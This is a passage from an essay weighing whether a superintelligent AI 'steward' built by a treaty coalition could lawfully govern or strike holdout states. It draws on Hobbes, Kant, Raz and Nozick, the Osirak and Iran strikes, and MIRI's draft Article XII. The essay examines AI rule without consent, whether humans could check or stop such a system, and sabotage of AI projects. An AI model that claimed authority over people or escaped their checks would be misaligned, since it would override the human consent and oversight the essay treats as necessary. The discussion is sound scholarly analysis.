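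Founders could reply that Lefkowitz was writing about the world of 2016, and that superintelligence ties everyone's survival to decisions made in a few buildings. They may well be right about AI development, but their reply supports a common authority only over the most dangerous part of it, and the steward would have powers of government. Guzman thinks international law relies far too much on consent, but even he doesn't propose anything close to that. He wants international organisations to issue bolder recommendations and states to feel more pressure to follow them, and he "would not support a limitless delegation of authority" to any international body.

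### Hobbes, Locke and Kant on those who refuse

Even if some common authority is necessary, the argument still needs its third and fourth premises, that states have a duty to submit to that authority and that others may force them to. Hobbes, Locke and Kant all considered people who refuse to join a political order, and founders could find some support in each, though less than they would want.

In Hobbes's account of how a state begins, people agree with one another to treat a ruler's acts as their own, and the majority chooses the ruler. A man who came to the assembly and voted against the winner has tacitly promised to accept the result, but one who never came must either submit or "be left in the condition of warre he was in before", where anyone may destroy him without injustice.

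Hobbes's account of the man who refuses to join a commonwealth gives the steward no authority over a holdout state, though a founder might quote it against one. The man who stays outside has no duty to obey the new ruler. Others may attack him, and he may attack them, because nothing is unjust in Hobbes's condition of war. By the same reasoning, the steward and the holdout could attack each other without injustice, and the holdout may have nuclear weapons. Hobbes did think that a promise to obey made out of fear was binding, so the holdout would owe obedience once it gave in. Modern treaty law rejects that view where the fear comes from an unlawful threat of force.

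The tacit promise also does not apply to a holdout that attended the negotiations. Unlike the members of Hobbes's assembly, delegates at a treaty conference know that their governments will decide later whether to ratify, so taking part commits them to very little.

John Locke holds in *Two Treatises of Government* that no one can be "subjected to the political power of another, without his own consent". Any number of people may form a community whose majority can bind its members, but those who do not join "are left as they were in the liberty of the state of nature". On this account, the founding states may create a steward and obey it themselves, while a state that refuses to join keeps the freedom it had.

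That freedom has limits. Locke thought that, where there is no government, everyone may punish offences against the law of nature, and that people form communities partly for greater security against outsiders. Building on Locke, the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a community could prohibit an outsider's risky acts if it compensated him. Locke's followers can therefore justify some force against a dangerous holdout, but these arguments do not establish a right to govern it.

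A holdout could also cite Locke against the founders. He lets people form a community because doing so "injures not the freedom of the rest". That is plausible for a village, but a coalition that creates a superintelligence may have power over every other country's army, industry and secrets from that day on. If so, the outsiders are less free than they were, and perhaps the founders needed their consent before building the steward. The founders can answer that neighbours have never had a veto over the rise of a great power. That is true, although no earlier power could have become so strong so quickly.

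Immanuel Kant comes closest to what the founders need. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that a person who lives near me under no law injures me even if he does nothing, because his lawless condition constantly threatens me. Kant concludes that I may compel him to enter a legal order with me or to move away. States cannot move away, and Kant also says that each state "may and should" demand that others join it in a constitution similar to a civil one, which is very nearly the third premise.

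Kant then rejected the fourth, because states already have legal constitutions of their own and so, in his view, have "outgrown compulsion" by outsiders to join a wider one. He thought states should, in theory, give up their lawless freedom and form a growing world republic. Since they do not want this, he settled for a voluntary league that would keep the peace without ruling its members. He hoped it would begin with one powerful and enlightened republic and spread as others joined.

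Kant's reason for the exemption looks weak when the danger crosses borders. A country's courts protect its citizens from each other but do little for people in other countries. If an unarmed hermit threatens me by living without law, a state with an unmonitored superintelligence threatens me much more. The best answer on Kant's behalf is that a people, unlike a person in the state of nature, already has public law to lose. Outsiders who break its government to bring it under a wider order may leave it with neither its own law nor the wider order. Kant calls a state "a society of men whom no one else has any right to command", and he prohibits forcible interference in its constitution, though he allows outsiders to help one side once a state has split in two.

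This answer works well for a decent state but badly for a tyranny whose people have little law to protect. It also applies to forcing a state to join, not to stopping one particular danger inside it. Founders can cite Hobbes for a licence to fight and Kant for a duty to join, but none of the three gives them a right to command a state that has not submitted.

### Whether better judgement gives a right to command

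Some modern philosophers think authority can arise without consent, and the best-known theory of this kind seems to suit a superintelligence well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that an authority's job is to serve the people under it. They already have reasons to act in certain ways. If a person would follow those reasons better by obeying someone's orders than by relying on his own judgement, that is normally enough to give the other person authority over him in the matter. The order then replaces his own weighing of the reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh.

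A factory owner, for example, has good reason not to cause an explosion. If she knows no chemistry and a chemist tells her which drums she must not store together, she will do better to obey than to guess. Similarly, a holdout has good reason not to release an AI that nobody can control, and the steward could judge far better than any ministry which training runs are safe. By Raz's test, the holdout should apparently obey the steward.

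Raz's theory supports the founders less than it first appears to, because it grants authority only on matters where the subject would do better by obeying. An adviser's expertise on training runs gives it no authority over school curricula. Raz also excluded matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people would include the choice of a spouse among these, and a nation may reasonably include its constitution, but preventing a global catastrophe surely does not qualify.

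The larger difficulty is whether the holdout can trust the steward. It would have to know that the steward's orders followed the holdout's own reasons, including its duties to its own people, and did not quietly favour the coalition that built the steward. In later work, Raz accepted that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them. People can inspect the chemist's record, and other chemists can check her, but a new steward has no such record. If the steward had advised on training runs for twenty years, and outsiders had checked its advice against events, a holdout that ignored it would be acting unreasonably, and Raz's argument would be strong.

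Lefkowitz similarly argues that international law can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even if it is neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. He also argues that people can reliably identify lawmaking bodies and courts that meet this standard. But he has human legislatures and courts in mind, and their workings are much easier to examine than those of a superintelligence.

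In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. Kant had made much the same objection about a superhuman mind. In a footnote, he imagines a "great Aeon", the most sublime reason he can conceive of apart from God. If he and the Aeon each do their duty in their own posts, Kant sees no reason why one of them should only command and the other only obey.

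Locke's view that no one may rule others without their consent is harder to apply to a superintelligence, because he based human equality on people belonging to the same species and having the same faculties. A superintelligence belongs to no species and has greater faculties. But Locke's premise explains only why humans are equals, and it would take a further argument to show that a creature of another kind may rule humans. Many people would accept such an argument for ruling cattle, which cannot understand a law or agree to one, but humans would still be able to do both.

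Estlund's idea of normative consent offers the founders another argument. Everyone accepts that consent extracted by a robber doesn't count, and Estlund argues that a refusal can also fail to count when refusing is wrong. Suppose that after a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured, and he replies that he does not accept her authority. It is wrong of him to refuse, so in Estlund's view he is under her authority as if he had agreed. By the same reasoning, if it would be wrong for a holdout state to reject the steward, the steward would have authority over that state.

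Critics doubt that wrongly refusing to agree can bind someone as agreeing would. A rich man who wrongly refuses to pledge money to a hospital has not pledged it. The passenger may simply have a duty to help the injured, and the attendant tells him how. Estlund can reply that the injured need one person to direct the rescue, so the duty includes accepting direction, and a passenger should not be able to escape it by refusing. This reply seems right in the case of the crash.

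A superintelligent steward differs from a flight attendant, whose role was settled before the flight and whose uniform everyone on board recognises. Two coalitions might each create a steward and call the other's a threat. A holdout might also accept the duty to prevent a catastrophe but offer to meet it in another way, such as joining a ban on building superintelligence or admitting human inspectors. If its ministers share the fears that led MIRI to propose a ban, their refusal to put a superintelligence in charge is not obviously wrong.

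They could also object to how the steward is set up. Kant defined despotism as government in which the power that makes the laws also carries them out, however well it behaves, and the stronger version of the steward would do both. Like Hobbes's ruler, who makes no promise to his subjects and so cannot break one, the steward would not be a party to the founding treaty. The treaty's limits would hold only if the steward's designers had managed to build them into the machine. The fifth premise is the weakest of the five. To strengthen it, a founder would need to show outsiders that the steward was reliable and that somebody could stop it if it was not.

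### How much a state's refusal should count

Several scholars think the consent of states deserves much less respect than lawyers give it. If they are right, a holdout's refusal is a less serious obstacle than it has appeared so far.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that a global institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it by consent, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Some people argue that requiring every state's consent protects weak countries from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this requirement would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies", and that weak countries usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them.

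They also doubt the consent of weak states that do join. A poor democracy can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization, so its membership is barely voluntary. Guzman describes how rich countries made strict patent and copyright rules a condition of membership, though most developing countries would have preferred not to have them. On one reading, the new organisation was replacing the old trading system, so developing countries could not keep what they had. If a holdout joined the founding treaty because the parties had left it no alternative, its consent would be legally valid in most cases, but it would be much weaker evidence that the steward had earned its authority.

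In place of universal consent, Buchanan and Keohane propose a strong presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it, though not all of them need to. The institution must also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and live up to its own procedures and goals. These are matters of degree, and an institution can be legitimate while falling short on one of them if the alternatives are bad enough. It must also give outsiders the information they need to criticise it and be open to revising the terms of its accountability.

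A competent steward might do very well on benefits. It could also publish its reasons for every order, but people might be unable to check the reasoning of a much more capable mind, which would also know what they were likely to find convincing. Buchanan and Keohane add that accountability requires somebody who can penalize failure. The human council could do this under the modest version of the steward, but barely under the stronger version. In either case, the council would represent the treaty's parties and not the holdout. Buchanan and Keohane make the same complaint about the World Bank, which has been highly accountable to its biggest donors and much less so to the people its rules affect.

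Their standard is also deliberately lenient. They wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which generally do not use coercion, and they say the stricter standard philosophers apply to states would be too strong for these bodies. That reason for leniency does not apply to a steward that can disable a country's data centres.

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano gives consent a larger role. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) defends consent against proposals to let majorities decide for the world. Álvarez (2016), discussing Christiano's earlier work, explains that Christiano prefers a fair association of democratic states to global democracy, partly because democracy presupposes that the people it binds have roughly equal stakes. A vote on fishing quotas, for example, matters far more to an island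 that lives on fish than to a landlocked country. Stakes are perhaps most nearly equal when the risk is extinction, so Christiano's objection to majority rule is much weaker there than for nearly everything else a government does.

Christiano also limits state consent where the international community has morally mandatory aims, which presumably include preventing a global catastrophe. A state that refused all cooperation against such a catastrophe merely because it preferred not to bother could not defend itself by citing its right to refuse. A holdout that prefers a ban to a steward would be in a much better position, because it gives serious reasons for rejecting one scheme and works towards the same end by another.

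In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), the international lawyer Nico Krisch expresses some sympathy for the case against consent but finds it one-sided, because it leaves out arguments about who is the right body to decide. He looked at competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism to see whether states were moving to lawmaking without consent. He found that international law stayed largely consensual, but that other forms of governance increasingly sidelined it. These were informal or unilateral, relied less on consent and often involved a marked hierarchy among states. Winning the argument about authority may therefore not protect a holdout, because the founders could drop their claim to rule it and pressure it by other means.

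A weaker demand than consent is that a state should have had a say. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies coordinate the regulation of advanced AI. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replied that the risks would not stop at the coalition's borders and that in any legitimate system "those expected to comply have had some part in shaping the rules". A country that received the founding treaty as a finished text could make this complaint, but not one that negotiated for three years, won several changes and then refused. Ryan wants a body with United Nations backing to restrict the most dangerous systems, but does not argue that having had a say would oblige a country to accept a general ruler.

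### When a government and its people disagree

Governments sign the treaties that their people live under. A dictator could therefore reject the founding treaty even though, as far as anyone can tell, four-fifths of his people would like to join.

Buchanan and Keohane give a dictator's refusal little weight because he has no right to speak for the country. Dismissing his refusal removes an objection to the steward's authority, but it doesn't mean the people have consented. Those who tell a pollster that they like the idea of a steward have not agreed to any particular terms, and the dictator will not let them vote. The steward might predict the result of a free vote very accurately, but a prediction can't replace the vote, because a ruler that could infer its own mandate from what it knew about people would never need to ask them anything.

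Founders might appeal to Kant, who defined freedom as obeying no external laws "except those to which I could have given consent", because this requires only that consent be possible. But the phrase is most naturally read as a limit on lawmakers, who must not impose a law that free people could never accept. Many possible laws pass that test, and they cannot all be binding, so passing it is not enough to make a law binding.

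A coalition that dismissed an autocracy's refusal because a dictator does not speak for his people would have to explain why ratification by its own autocratic members gave the steward authority over their people. Guzman notes that governments may fail to represent their citizens, but concludes that the international system must accept them as representatives unless it is willing to examine how each one works. The steward could examine them, perhaps very well, but it would then be deciding which refusals of its own rule were valid.

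Suppose a democracy rejects the treaty in a referendum by 60% to 40%. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, the political theorist Anna Stilz observes that a lasting solution to climate change will probably need international institutions with authority over many matters that nations have long decided for themselves, and that those institutions may have to depart from consent. That conflicts with a people's claim to govern itself, which a referendum expresses about as clearly as anything can. On Locke's account, the 40% who wanted to join have no grievance, since they belong to a community in which the majority decides.

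Buchanan and Keohane would presume in the voters' favour, but with an exception. A body set up to restrain unjust wars remains legitimate even if a democracy waging one objects. By the same reasoning, voters have no right to approve an uncontrolled superintelligence that could kill people in other countries who had no vote. Buchanan and Keohane see a deep flaw in democracies, which answer to their own citizens but not to the foreigners their decisions affect.

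However, staying out of the treaty and building a superintelligence are separate decisions, and voters could make them separately. Staying out mainly affects who will govern those voters, while building a superintelligence affects everybody. The founders are entitled to resist a decision to build one, whether it comes from a democracy or a dictator, because the danger is the same. They have more reason to respect a refusal to join when it comes from the referendum than from the dictator's decree, but neither country has accepted the steward as its ruler.

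### A holdout that builds no advanced AI

Suppose a country of ten million people has voted to stay out of the treaty. It has no large data centres and threatens nobody. Would the steward have the authority to tax it, inspect it, or shut down a dangerous laboratory there?

The argument from danger does not support a tax, so founders would have to argue from fairness. The steward protects the whole world from rogue AI, and this country enjoys the protection while the parties pay for it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held in 1955 that people who benefit when others restrict themselves under common rules owe the same restraint in return. Nozick replied that people cannot put someone in their debt by giving him benefits he never asked for. The country could not decline this protection if it tried, but Nozick's reply is more convincing for luxuries than for survival, which anyone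 would want. The country may well owe a modest contribution towards the cost of keeping everyone alive, but it would need a part in settling the amount, and the contribution would not extend to the rest of the steward's budget. The steward could reasonably request this money, but it has no authority to levy a tax.

Whether inspection is justified depends on what the country has. If satellite pictures and chip sales show no means of training an advanced AI, there is nothing to inspect for. But if the national weather service buys 50,000 advanced chips, other countries can fairly demand reassurance, and Kant's remark about living beside a constant threat begins to apply. The holdout should then give them some evidence of what the chips are doing. It may choose how, perhaps by inviting inspectors from a neutral country or letting a trusted foreign university monitor the machines. Because several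 methods would do, the duty to reassure does not oblige it to accept the steward as inspector. There would be a case for inspecting the holdout against its will only if it refused every reasonable method, and that would be a case for permissible force.

The laboratory is the hardest of the three. Suppose its scientists are altering influenza viruses to spread more easily, and the steward calculates that the air filters will probably fail within months. The work involves no AI, but an escape could kill millions abroad. The government would have a duty to prevent that even if the steward did not exist. If the steward shares its calculation and the country's own engineers confirm it, the government must act because the filters are likely to fail, and the steward has acted as a very good adviser.

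Suppose, though, that the engineers cannot follow the calculation and have no time to learn, but the steward has a long public record of being right about such things. Raz's argument then applies almost perfectly, because the government would do better by obeying than by judging for itself, and being right matters more here than deciding alone. The steward would have something close to real authority over a state that never consented. That authority would cover that experiment for as long as the danger lasted, and only if the steward also prohibited the same work in the parties' laboratories, since Kant thought that nobody may lawfully bind others by a law that does not bind him too. This reasoning would not support an order to close the country's other laboratories or to submit all future research for approval.

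## Using force to stop a danger in a state outside the treaty

Even without authority over a holdout, the parties might be permitted to use force to stop a specific dangerous activity of that state, because of the harm this prevents. This permission is narrower than authority. If the parties disabled a training run, the holdout would still owe the steward no taxes or reports, and it could use the building for something else.

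Acting on the smaller claim can still kill people. A missile that hits a data centre, for example, can kill workers who mostly had no say in what they were training. Force is therefore justified only if the danger is grave and likely, gentler methods cannot stop it, and the force does no more harm than it prevents. Law and ordinary morality both set roughly these conditions, but they are much less clear about how imminent the danger must be.

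### Self-defence before an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. The Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must report to the Council immediately, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

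On a strict reading of Article 51, the attack must already have happened or begun. *Self-Defence, Pernicious Doctrines, Peremptory Norms* (O'Connell 2019) supports this reading with the drafting history. Early drafts of the Charter did not mention self-defence. Latin American governments asked for the article in 1945 because they were planning a mutual defence pact and feared that Article 2(4) would stop them from helping a neighbour. The American delegation, which supplied the text, considered allowing self-defence against an expected attack and rejected the idea. Harold Stassen, one of the delegates, said the delegation did not want states to invoke the right until an attack had taken place.

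Opponents answer that an "inherent" right is one that states already had, and that it covered attacks about to happen. They rely on the Caroline affair of December 1837, when a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and seized and burned an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Webster spoke for the injured country, so he had reason to make the test hard to pass. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes his test along with the Pentagon's law of war manual, which recognises a right to respond to "imminent attacks".

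In 2002 the US government argued that the concept of an imminent threat had to be adapted to terrorists and rogue states, which might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. Some lawyers now ask whether a state has reached its last real chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is months away. A UN panel of senior statesmen took a narrower view in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack but left more distant threats to the Security Council, reasoning that if one state were allowed to act alone against them, every state would be.

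The treaty's founders would much prefer the last-chance test, because once a holdout had finished training a dangerous model, it could copy the model to computers elsewhere, and destroying the original data centre would achieve little. The best time to strike would be before training finished, when nobody could be sure what the model would be able to do.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would make plutonium for Iraqi bombs. The Israeli government argued that this was its last chance to strike, because a raid after the reactor began operating would have spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international inspection.

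The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid twelve days later. Resolution 487 called it a "clear violation" of the Charter and recognised Iraq's right to redress. Britain's delegate echoed Webster, saying there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected only that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On her view, a similar raid might be lawful once diplomacy had failed.

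Iraq did not give up after the raid, and inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about how far the raid caused it. A holdout that lost one data centre might likewise hide the next, at great expense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, estimates that burying a leading AI project deep underground could push its total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

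In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, days after Israel began its own attack. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of the "collective self-defence of our troops and our ally Israel". *US Strikes on Iran Are Illegal and Set a Troubling Precedent* argues that strikes without evidence of an imminent threat could make pre-emptive attacks acceptable everywhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI draw the opposite lesson in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence in this way. The strike does show that a powerful state will bomb a facility over what it might later produce. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause allowing force, and no treaty body ordered the attack.

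A much larger attack followed on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, two days after negotiators in Geneva had agreed to keep talking, as Davit Khachatryan recounts in *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026), for the Center for International Policy. The American government's legal statement of 21 April, which the Jewish Virtual Library reprints as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), largely avoids the problem of imminence by describing the operation as the latest round of an armed conflict already under way. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired army officer, had made a similar argument in *America is fighting a war that Iran chose* (2026), but granted that the government might struggle to answer its critics on imminence without releasing secrets.

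Most published legal opinion held that the attack was unlawful. Shortly before it, Michael Schmitt and his co-authors had written that any American strike in the circumstances would break the ban on force, according to the Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026). More than a hundred specialists called the attack a clear violation in an open letter that Globeistan republished as *Over 100 international law experts warn*. A reply to the American statement on the website Just Security dismissed the "ongoing armed conflict" as a distraction, because the American government had not shown that Iran had committed an armed attack on either country.

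Governments criticized the strikes less than the lawyers did. France, Germany and Britain called on Iran to negotiate and did not say whether the strikes were lawful, and Australia's prime minister supported the strikes. The law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that such mild responses reflect dissatisfaction with the existing law. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply in Just Security, rejects their argument and calls the attack a war of aggression. Khachatryan fears that the principle has no limit if anticipated capability is enough to justify an attack and the attacker alone assesses that capability.

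Christian Tams, O'Connell's co-author, thinks state practice can change the Charter's meaning, but O'Connell argues that states cannot loosen a peremptory norm by breaking it. If Tams is right, the contrast between 1981 and 2026 helps the founders a little, though the silence of governments that depend on American protection is poor evidence of what they think the law is.

### Whether an AI project can count as an attack

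A training run is further from an armed attack than a reactor is, since a reactor can produce material for a weapon that a government would then choose to use. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), considered whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI research. They concluded that this research was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not respond to it in self-defence.

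Founders may answer that Corn and Jensen had an ordinary technological race in mind, not a machine that might kill everyone. But the disaster that MIRI fears most is an accident, in which no state attacks another. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered American claims of self-defence against Iran and asked whether Iran had aimed the alleged attacks at the United States. A holdout whose system escaped would not have aimed an attack at anyone, and its own people would probably be among the first to die.

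The legal doctrine of necessity fits accidents better. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. The ship flew Liberia's flag, but nobody protested. However, bombing an abandoned ship is very different from bombing a building in a foreign country. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility also do not let necessity excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. Necessity might therefore excuse hacking into a data centre, but probably not bombing it.

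Hacking may not require a legal justification for using force, because Corn and Jensen think that corrupting an AI's training data would usually not count as force. They also think a carefully designed operation might avoid being an unlawful intervention. Many governments disagree. An article in Lawfare reports the African Union's position that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state's territory is unlawful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better monitoring could protect AI projects from covert sabotage and leave their rivals with only the threat of missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

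By the autumn of 2026, lawyers were discussing these dangers more openly. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urge rapid international efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on AI development. If they are right, a coalition that bombed a data centre before offering mutual, verifiable limits would struggle to show that force was necessary.

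### What the parties would owe a holdout they stopped

If the danger is real and the parties can stop it, an argument in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) implies that they must also compensate that state. Nozick imagines people without a government who hire protective associations to defend their rights. One association comes to dominate the area, but a few independents refuse to join and punish wrongs themselves. Their methods are unreliable, so they may punish innocent people.

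Nozick thinks the association may forbid the independents to use these methods on its clients. Anybody may resist a dangerous procedure, so the association has no special right to impose the ban, but it is strong enough to enforce it. It must then compensate the independents for the disadvantage. Nozick compares them to an epileptic whom society forbids to drive. He might never have hurt anyone, so the people who are safer because of the ban should help pay for his taxis. For the independents, the cheapest compensation would probably be protection against the association's own clients.

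Whether the holdout is owed compensation depends on what it wanted to do. Nozick restricts compensation to activities that people generally engage in and that matter in their lives, such as driving. He excludes someone who wants to play Russian roulette with other people's heads. A government about to release a system that will probably kill everyone is doing something very similar, so the treaty's parties owe it nothing for stopping it.

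The parties would be running a superintelligence themselves, so the holdout could reasonably object that it alone was forbidden to have one. They would owe it a fair substitute for what a safe system could have given its people, such as medicines, scientific results and the use of AI tools. They should also pay compensation for any harmless equipment they destroyed and any people they injured or killed, and for all the damage if the site turned out to have posed no danger. This compensation should not depend on the holdout joining the treaty, because the parties would then be buying its consent.

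Security is harder to replace, because a government may want its own superintelligence mainly out of fear of its neighbour's, and money won't remove that fear. By Nozick's reasoning, the parties would have to guarantee the holdout's safety from themselves and from the steward. The holdout would need some way to enforce that guarantee, perhaps through outside officials who could suspend the steward's operations against it. If the parties could not offer this, stopping the project might still be justified to save lives, but the holdout would have a serious grievance.

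Critics may worry that states would start reckless projects in order to be paid to stop them. Nozick's answer is that paying people to abandon something they planned only for the payment is close to blackmail. Founders might struggle to tell which projects were started only for the payment.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

MIRI's proposed ban has the most detailed available rules for attacking an AI project, and calls such attacks Protective Actions. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Article XII begins by declaring that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten all the parties. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the same drafters, compares even one superintelligence created by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

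Any party may act alone, without a prior vote by the treaty's council. It needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out work aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to do so. The article does not specify who decides whether the evidence is credible. Its idea of imminence also differs greatly from Webster's, because it applies to the start of the work rather than to an attack.

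This standard is difficult to narrow because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a low limit in the full MIRI text. They would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Exceeding the limit would not be enough to justify an attack under Article XII, because the work must aim at superintelligence, but outsiders can measure a project's size much more easily than its aim.

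A party should use force only as a last resort, after trying measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but it may skip these measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". If training can finish in weeks and sanctions take years to work, a government could call almost any case time-sensitive.

The party may then use cyberattacks to sabotage the project, seize chips, destroy AI hardware or disable facilities that directly enable the work. It must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a broad exception. Large data centres commonly serve many customers unconnected to a suspicious training run. On 3 March 2026, news reports said that Iranian drones had hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes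 this as apparently the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company.

Article XII forbids using an attack as a pretext for taking territory or resources or for changing a government. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, though it may delay this for security reasons. The attack ends when the treaty's inspectors certify that the work has ceased, when the surrender or destruction of the equipment is verified, or when the attacker decides that the threat has abated. The draft calls the inspecting body AIAI in one clause and ISIA in another, a small error that negotiators would need to fix because the rule determines when an attack ends.

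After a party acts, the Executive Council examines whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and reports to all the parties. Under the unanimity rule in Scher and colleagues' version, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. A party may also complain that another has misused Article XII, but a holdout cannot. The article provides no compensation, even for a mistake.

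The parties promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate for it. Accepting intervention in advance has some precedent, since members of the African Union have given it a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide or other grave crimes. But a holdout has made no such promise, and it cannot violate the articles cited against it in the draft, because they do not bind it. If an attack on it broke the UN Charter, the holdout could defend itself under Article 51 and ask its allies to help. Some of those allies might be parties to the ban, but their promise would not protect the attacker, because Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty.

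### Mistakes, pretexts and a judge in its own case

A founding treaty might copy Article XII and let the steward decide when to act. The steward could be much more accurate than a human intelligence agency and still make many mistakes, because dangerous projects would be rare. Suppose five of the 1,000 large data centres outside the treaty are training something dangerous. If the steward correctly flags 95% of the dangerous sites and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it will flag about five dangerous sites and twenty harmless ones. If it attacked every site it flagged, about four in five attacks would hit a harmless one.

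Founders can reply that one missed project might kill billions, so even a 20% chance of danger is intolerable. That is a strong reason to investigate all 25 sites, but a weaker reason to bomb them while inspections could still identify the dangerous ones, particularly if one belongs to a nuclear power. The case for force would be stronger if a government refused every reasonable form of inspection, since honest operators have less to hide, though the government might be protecting military secrets.

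An attacker may also use the danger as a pretext, knowing that it is small. Fair Observer's *International Law Won’t Save Us in the Iran War* (2026) argues that powerful states can easily manipulate the idea of imminence. The attack on Iran is a discouraging example. Its defenders appealed to self-defence, but Khachatryan reports that Trump explicitly made regime change a goal. MIRI's public statement of aims would help outsiders notice when an operation had gone beyond its purpose. A steward might also be less tempted than a president by territory or elections, but its founders would have chosen its aims, and they would benefit from keeping the only superintelligence in the world.

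Khachatryan invokes the principle that nobody may be judge in his own case. A steward deciding whether a rival AI was too dangerous to exist would come close to breaking it. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would nevertheless let an AI lawfully authorise pre-emptive force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call highly provocative. The best argument for their position is that if the steward had proved much better than people at identifying dangerous projects, ignoring its warning could lead to many deaths.

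The founders could use that skill without letting the steward decide alone. The steward could present its evidence to a small panel that included experts from states outside the treaty. A government would order any attack and answer for it before the Security Council. This would delay an attack by hours or days, which might be too long in the worst emergency. But most projects take months to build and train, so the panel could do much of its work before the emergency.

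### If the holdout strikes first

The holdout could make the same case against the steward. To the holdout, a coalition preparing to switch on a governing superintelligence looks ready to do something irreversible that could kill or subjugate everyone. Article XII's opening claim, that superintelligence anywhere threatens everybody, would also apply to the founders' machine. If states may use force when they have a last chance to prevent disaster, the holdout could claim that right just before the steward starts work.

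The holdout might be able to attack the treaty's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage or attack any rival's bid for an AI monopoly, and they note that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. If the treaty took three years to negotiate, its opponents would have plenty of time to locate the data centres.

Founders will say that the cases differ because their system is safe and the holdout's is not. If so, the difference matters a great deal morally. A man who shoots a surgeon because he mistakes her for a murderer may have an excuse, but he was not right to shoot, and her colleagues may stop him. The same would be true of a holdout that sincerely but wrongly attacked a safe steward. But each side would believe it was in the right, so a legal rule allowing whoever is right to strike first would restrain neither. That is why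 the 2004 panel refused to let states act alone against distant threats.

The founders would do better to give the holdout evidence it could check. They could let its engineers examine the steward before activation, accept limits on what the steward may do outside the treaty, and submit their own training runs to the inspections they demand of others. A holdout that attacked after this would have a weak claim to self-defence. If the founders instead built the steward in secret and asked for trust, the holdout could reasonably fear that waiting would leave it defenceless, and would have much the same reason to strike early that Israel gave for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

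## Plans of the 1940s and 1950s for a world authority, and what they said of states that refused

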